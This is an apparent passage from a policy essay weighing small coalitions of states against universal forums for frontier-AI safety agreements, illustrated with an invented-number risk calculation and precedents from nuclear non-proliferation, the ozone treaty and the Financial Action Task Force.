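States also compete over AI, whereas those in the pollution model care only about the water. If an American developer had to spend six months testing a model while a Chinese rival spent one month, it could lose its lead, and Congress might object. Unequal terms might therefore be unacceptable to the states with the stricter ones, even if they made the world safer.

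Research on trade agreements partly supports each side. Gilligan points out that the 23 founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 did not keep protectionist countries out, and that India joined early. But Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the agreement and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade between members as membership grew. Chacha and Nussipov's *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* argues that the trade-off appears when a group negotiates its first agreement, but predicts none in follow-up deals with outsiders.

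Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the dilemma is "too simple", because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. This seems right for AI, since a government that refuses foreign inspectors might still accept a strict duty to report accidents.

### What a club can offer, and withhold

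In economics, a club is a group whose members share a benefit that they can keep from outsiders, an idea that James Buchanan developed in 1965. Protection from AI accidents doesn't fit this definition well, because if American and British rules stop a dangerous model from escaping, Russia and Iran are safer too.

Research on environmental treaties addresses the same problem. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that a coalition is usually expected to last if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Many models predict disappointing coalitions because states can free ride on others' efforts. A club can counter this by offering members a benefit it can withhold from non-members. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed that a climate club put tariffs on imports from non-members.

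The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and others under which states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries to be certified themselves. It also suggests sharing AI resources with countries far from the frontier, and cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

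*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, makes one of the most detailed cases for starting with democracies. It proposes that they share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would later admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world. Amodei has a commercial interest in the chip controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but that does not make his argument wrong.

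The Trump administration already has a club of this kind, Pax Silica, but without the safety rules. About two dozen countries have joined the initiative, which aims to protect supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. By August 2026 the State Department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI to choose between the American coalition and China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Kazakhstan, a member of Pax Silica, had signed the WAICO agreement in July.

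A group can also be small without being like-minded. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council. They would add other powerful states as needed, but keep the number low so that the council could act quickly. OpenAI has suggested a broader body, resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would link the American testing centre with AI safety institutes elsewhere and include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that the White House might not welcome the proposal.

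### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows when each approach would work better. Three states each have a 4% chance per year of causing a serious AI accident. A strict testing rule cuts a state's risk to 1%, while a weak rule that all three would accept cuts it to 2.5%.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that an accident in one state does not change the chance of an accident in another. The chance that all three states avoid an accident is then the product of their separate chances of avoiding one, and the joint risk, the chance of at least one accident, is 1 minus that product.

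| Arrangement | Risk in each state | Calculation | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4%, 4%, 4% | 1 − (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96) | 11.5% |
| Strict rule in two states | 1%, 1%, 4% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.96) | 5.9% |
| Strict rule in all three | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) | 3.0% |
| Weak rule in all three | 2.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% | 1 − (0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975) | 7.3% |
| Strict rule in two, and the third speeds up | 1%, 1%, 6% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.94) | 7.9% |
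| Strict rule in two, weak rule in the third | 1%, 1%, 2.5% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.975) | 4.4% |

If the third state's risk stays at 4%, a strict rule for two states is safer (5.9% combined risk) than a weak rule for all three (7.3%). If being left out makes the third state hurry and its risk rises above about 5.4%, the weak rule becomes safer. At 6%, for example, the combined risk under the strict rule is 7.9%. Even if the third state's risk would stay at 4%, a somewhat stronger common rule that cut each state's risk to just under 2% would be safer than the strict rule for two.

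The last row applies Gilligan's idea. Two states keep the strict rule and the third accepts the weak one, which lowers the joint risk to 4.4%. Only a strict rule for all three lowers it further. This option is unavailable in a forum where every state must accept the same duties.

Dropping the assumption of independence can change the answer. Developers in different countries use similar methods, and some build on the same published models, so one hidden flaw could cause accidents in several places at once. In the extreme case, where accidents coincide as much as the separate risks allow, the joint risk equals that of the most dangerous state. A strict rule for two states then leaves a risk of 4%, while a weak rule for all states leaves 2.5%. Shared flaws therefore strengthen the case for including every state, even in a modest agreement.

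The example also covers only one year, whereas both camps hope to reach strict rules for everyone eventually. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 46% if the strict pair never grows and 53% if the weak rule never improves. If either arrangement becomes a strict rule for all three after three years, the chance falls to 33% starting from the strict pair and 36% starting from the weak rule. The starting point then changes the risk by three percentage points, much less than adopting the strict rule does.

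Theory gives some reason to expect a small group to grow. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and become large. It also contrasts lasting agreements, which are narrow and deep, with broad, shallow ones that do not last. The G7's Friends Group grew quickly while requiring little of its members, which is a reason for caution about relying on a small group to grow.

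Safety ideas can also spread without a treaty. China has an association that serves as a counterpart to Western safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment sees it as evidence that these ideas can cross political systems and take a local form. This could help either approach, since a state might adopt a precaution without joining the group that developed it.

### What the disagreement is really about

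Supporters of small groups and supporters of universal forums can both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how much including a reluctant state would weaken the rules and how an excluded state would react.

Leaving China out would not by itself produce a strict agreement, because in 2026 the United States has been at least as strong an opponent of binding international rules. An alliance of democracies would still have to persuade the US government. People usually think of China as the reluctant state, and it did refuse the more specific text in Seoul, but Chinese officials have also asked for limits that Western safety researchers would recognise. MIRI quotes one who wanted governments to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur".

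The reaction of an excluded state is harder to predict, partly because "exclusion" can mean either not being invited or being cut off from chips. Not being invited does China little harm and probably has no direct effect on how fast its companies work. Cutting off its chips is much more serious and could raise or lower the risk. Amodei credits American export controls with much of the US lead in AI. If a shortage of chips slowed the third state in the example and reduced its risk to 3%, the strict pair's joint risk would fall to 4.9%. If the shortage instead led it to skip safety tests to catch up, the risk would rise.

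In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's plan needs an answer to that question, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind might spend more on its own chips, steal more technology or take greater risks with its models.

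Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also think that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to obtain a deal that slows both countries. This differs from Amodei's coalition, which would deny chips to adversaries as a lasting policy. A threat works in bargaining only if the United States is willing to withdraw it, and trading away chip controls would be very damaging politically.

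### How much China weighs

The third state in the example is as dangerous as each of the others, but China was probably less important than that in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index for that year counted 61 notable models from American institutions, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. These counts don't measure how capable each model was, but they suggest why some officials thought China could join later.

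The gap in capability now seems to be a matter of months, even to people who want to keep China behind. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Amodei describing China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country likeliest to overtake it. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports his estimate that Chinese and open-source developers could match Anthropic's Mythos model within six to twelve months. This is one executive's judgement rather than a measurement, and developers in both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

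The American advantage looks more secure in computing power, where Anthropic says democracies have a "substantial lead". More computing power lets a country train more models and run more copies of them, so China would not equal the United States just by matching an American model a few months late.

The short gap is a problem for a plan that slows only one side. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. If Amodei's estimate is right, a year's delay could use up the whole American lead unless China slowed too. China might slow somewhat anyway, because it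 has fewer chips and its developers learn from American models. But a longer delay would depend more on China's agreement. Amodei allows for this by saying the steps need not happen strictly in order.

No other absent state matters nearly as much. Leaving Russia, Indonesia and South Africa out of a first agreement on training would add little to the risk, though it might make the agreement less legitimate. Their participation would matter more in an agreement on how people use AI, because criminals can run a downloaded model from any country.

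### Nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and dirty money

#### The nuclear non-proliferation treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most often cited precedent for cooperation between rivals. It fits Gilligan's argument well because it set different terms for different states. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others agreed not to acquire any in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty also started with only some states. China and France did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

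The United States and the Soviet Union could sponsor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together because it mainly restrained other countries. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrain the two leading countries. The IAEA's inspectors could also count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but owners use the same chips for harmless and dangerous work, and methods for telling the two apart are still unreliable. A finished model can fit on a few hard drives, and no inspector can recover it once it has spread.

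Sebastian Mallaby draws a different lesson from nuclear history in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that a somewhat stronger China might even be "a stabilizing thing", since the only country to use atomic bombs did so while no other country had them. This may be true of deliberate attacks, which fear of retaliation can deter. But that fear does not prevent accidents, which could also happen in a second country working at the frontier.

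#### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer is the most encouraging example. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, and Gilligan notes that these members together accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases it covered. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991, and every other UN member eventually did too.

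Both camps can cite the Montreal Protocol as a success because it started with few states, but those states caused most of the ozone depletion. A comparable first agreement on frontier AI would need the United States and China, and perhaps few others. An agreement among the G7 and its partners without China would be more like an ozone treaty that left out one of the two largest producers.

Governments also gave up little by banning CFCs, because companies were developing substitutes that could do most of the same jobs. Nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI that offers the same military and economic advantages. Scientists could check whether the policy was working by measuring CFCs in the air, but a government can't measure how far it has reduced the chance of an AI accident that has never happened.

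#### The Financial Action Task Force

The best precedent for starting with a small group is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with 16 members. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards, including many that had no part in writing them. China joined in 2007, and Russia had belonged for two decades when the organisation suspended it in February 2023.

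Its commitments remained meaningful as it grew because members assess one another in detail and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks apply extra checks to business with those countries, which raises the cost of trade and investment. The Hiroshima Process has no such reviews and no penalty for staying out.

The penalty worked because almost every country needs access to banks in New York and London. The closest equivalent in AI is access to American chips and models, which gives Washington real influence over countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. Washington has less influence over China, which makes its own chips, though worse ones, and publishes models that other countries can use without American permission. A club could therefore spread a testing standard widely and still fail to bring in China, the most important outsider.
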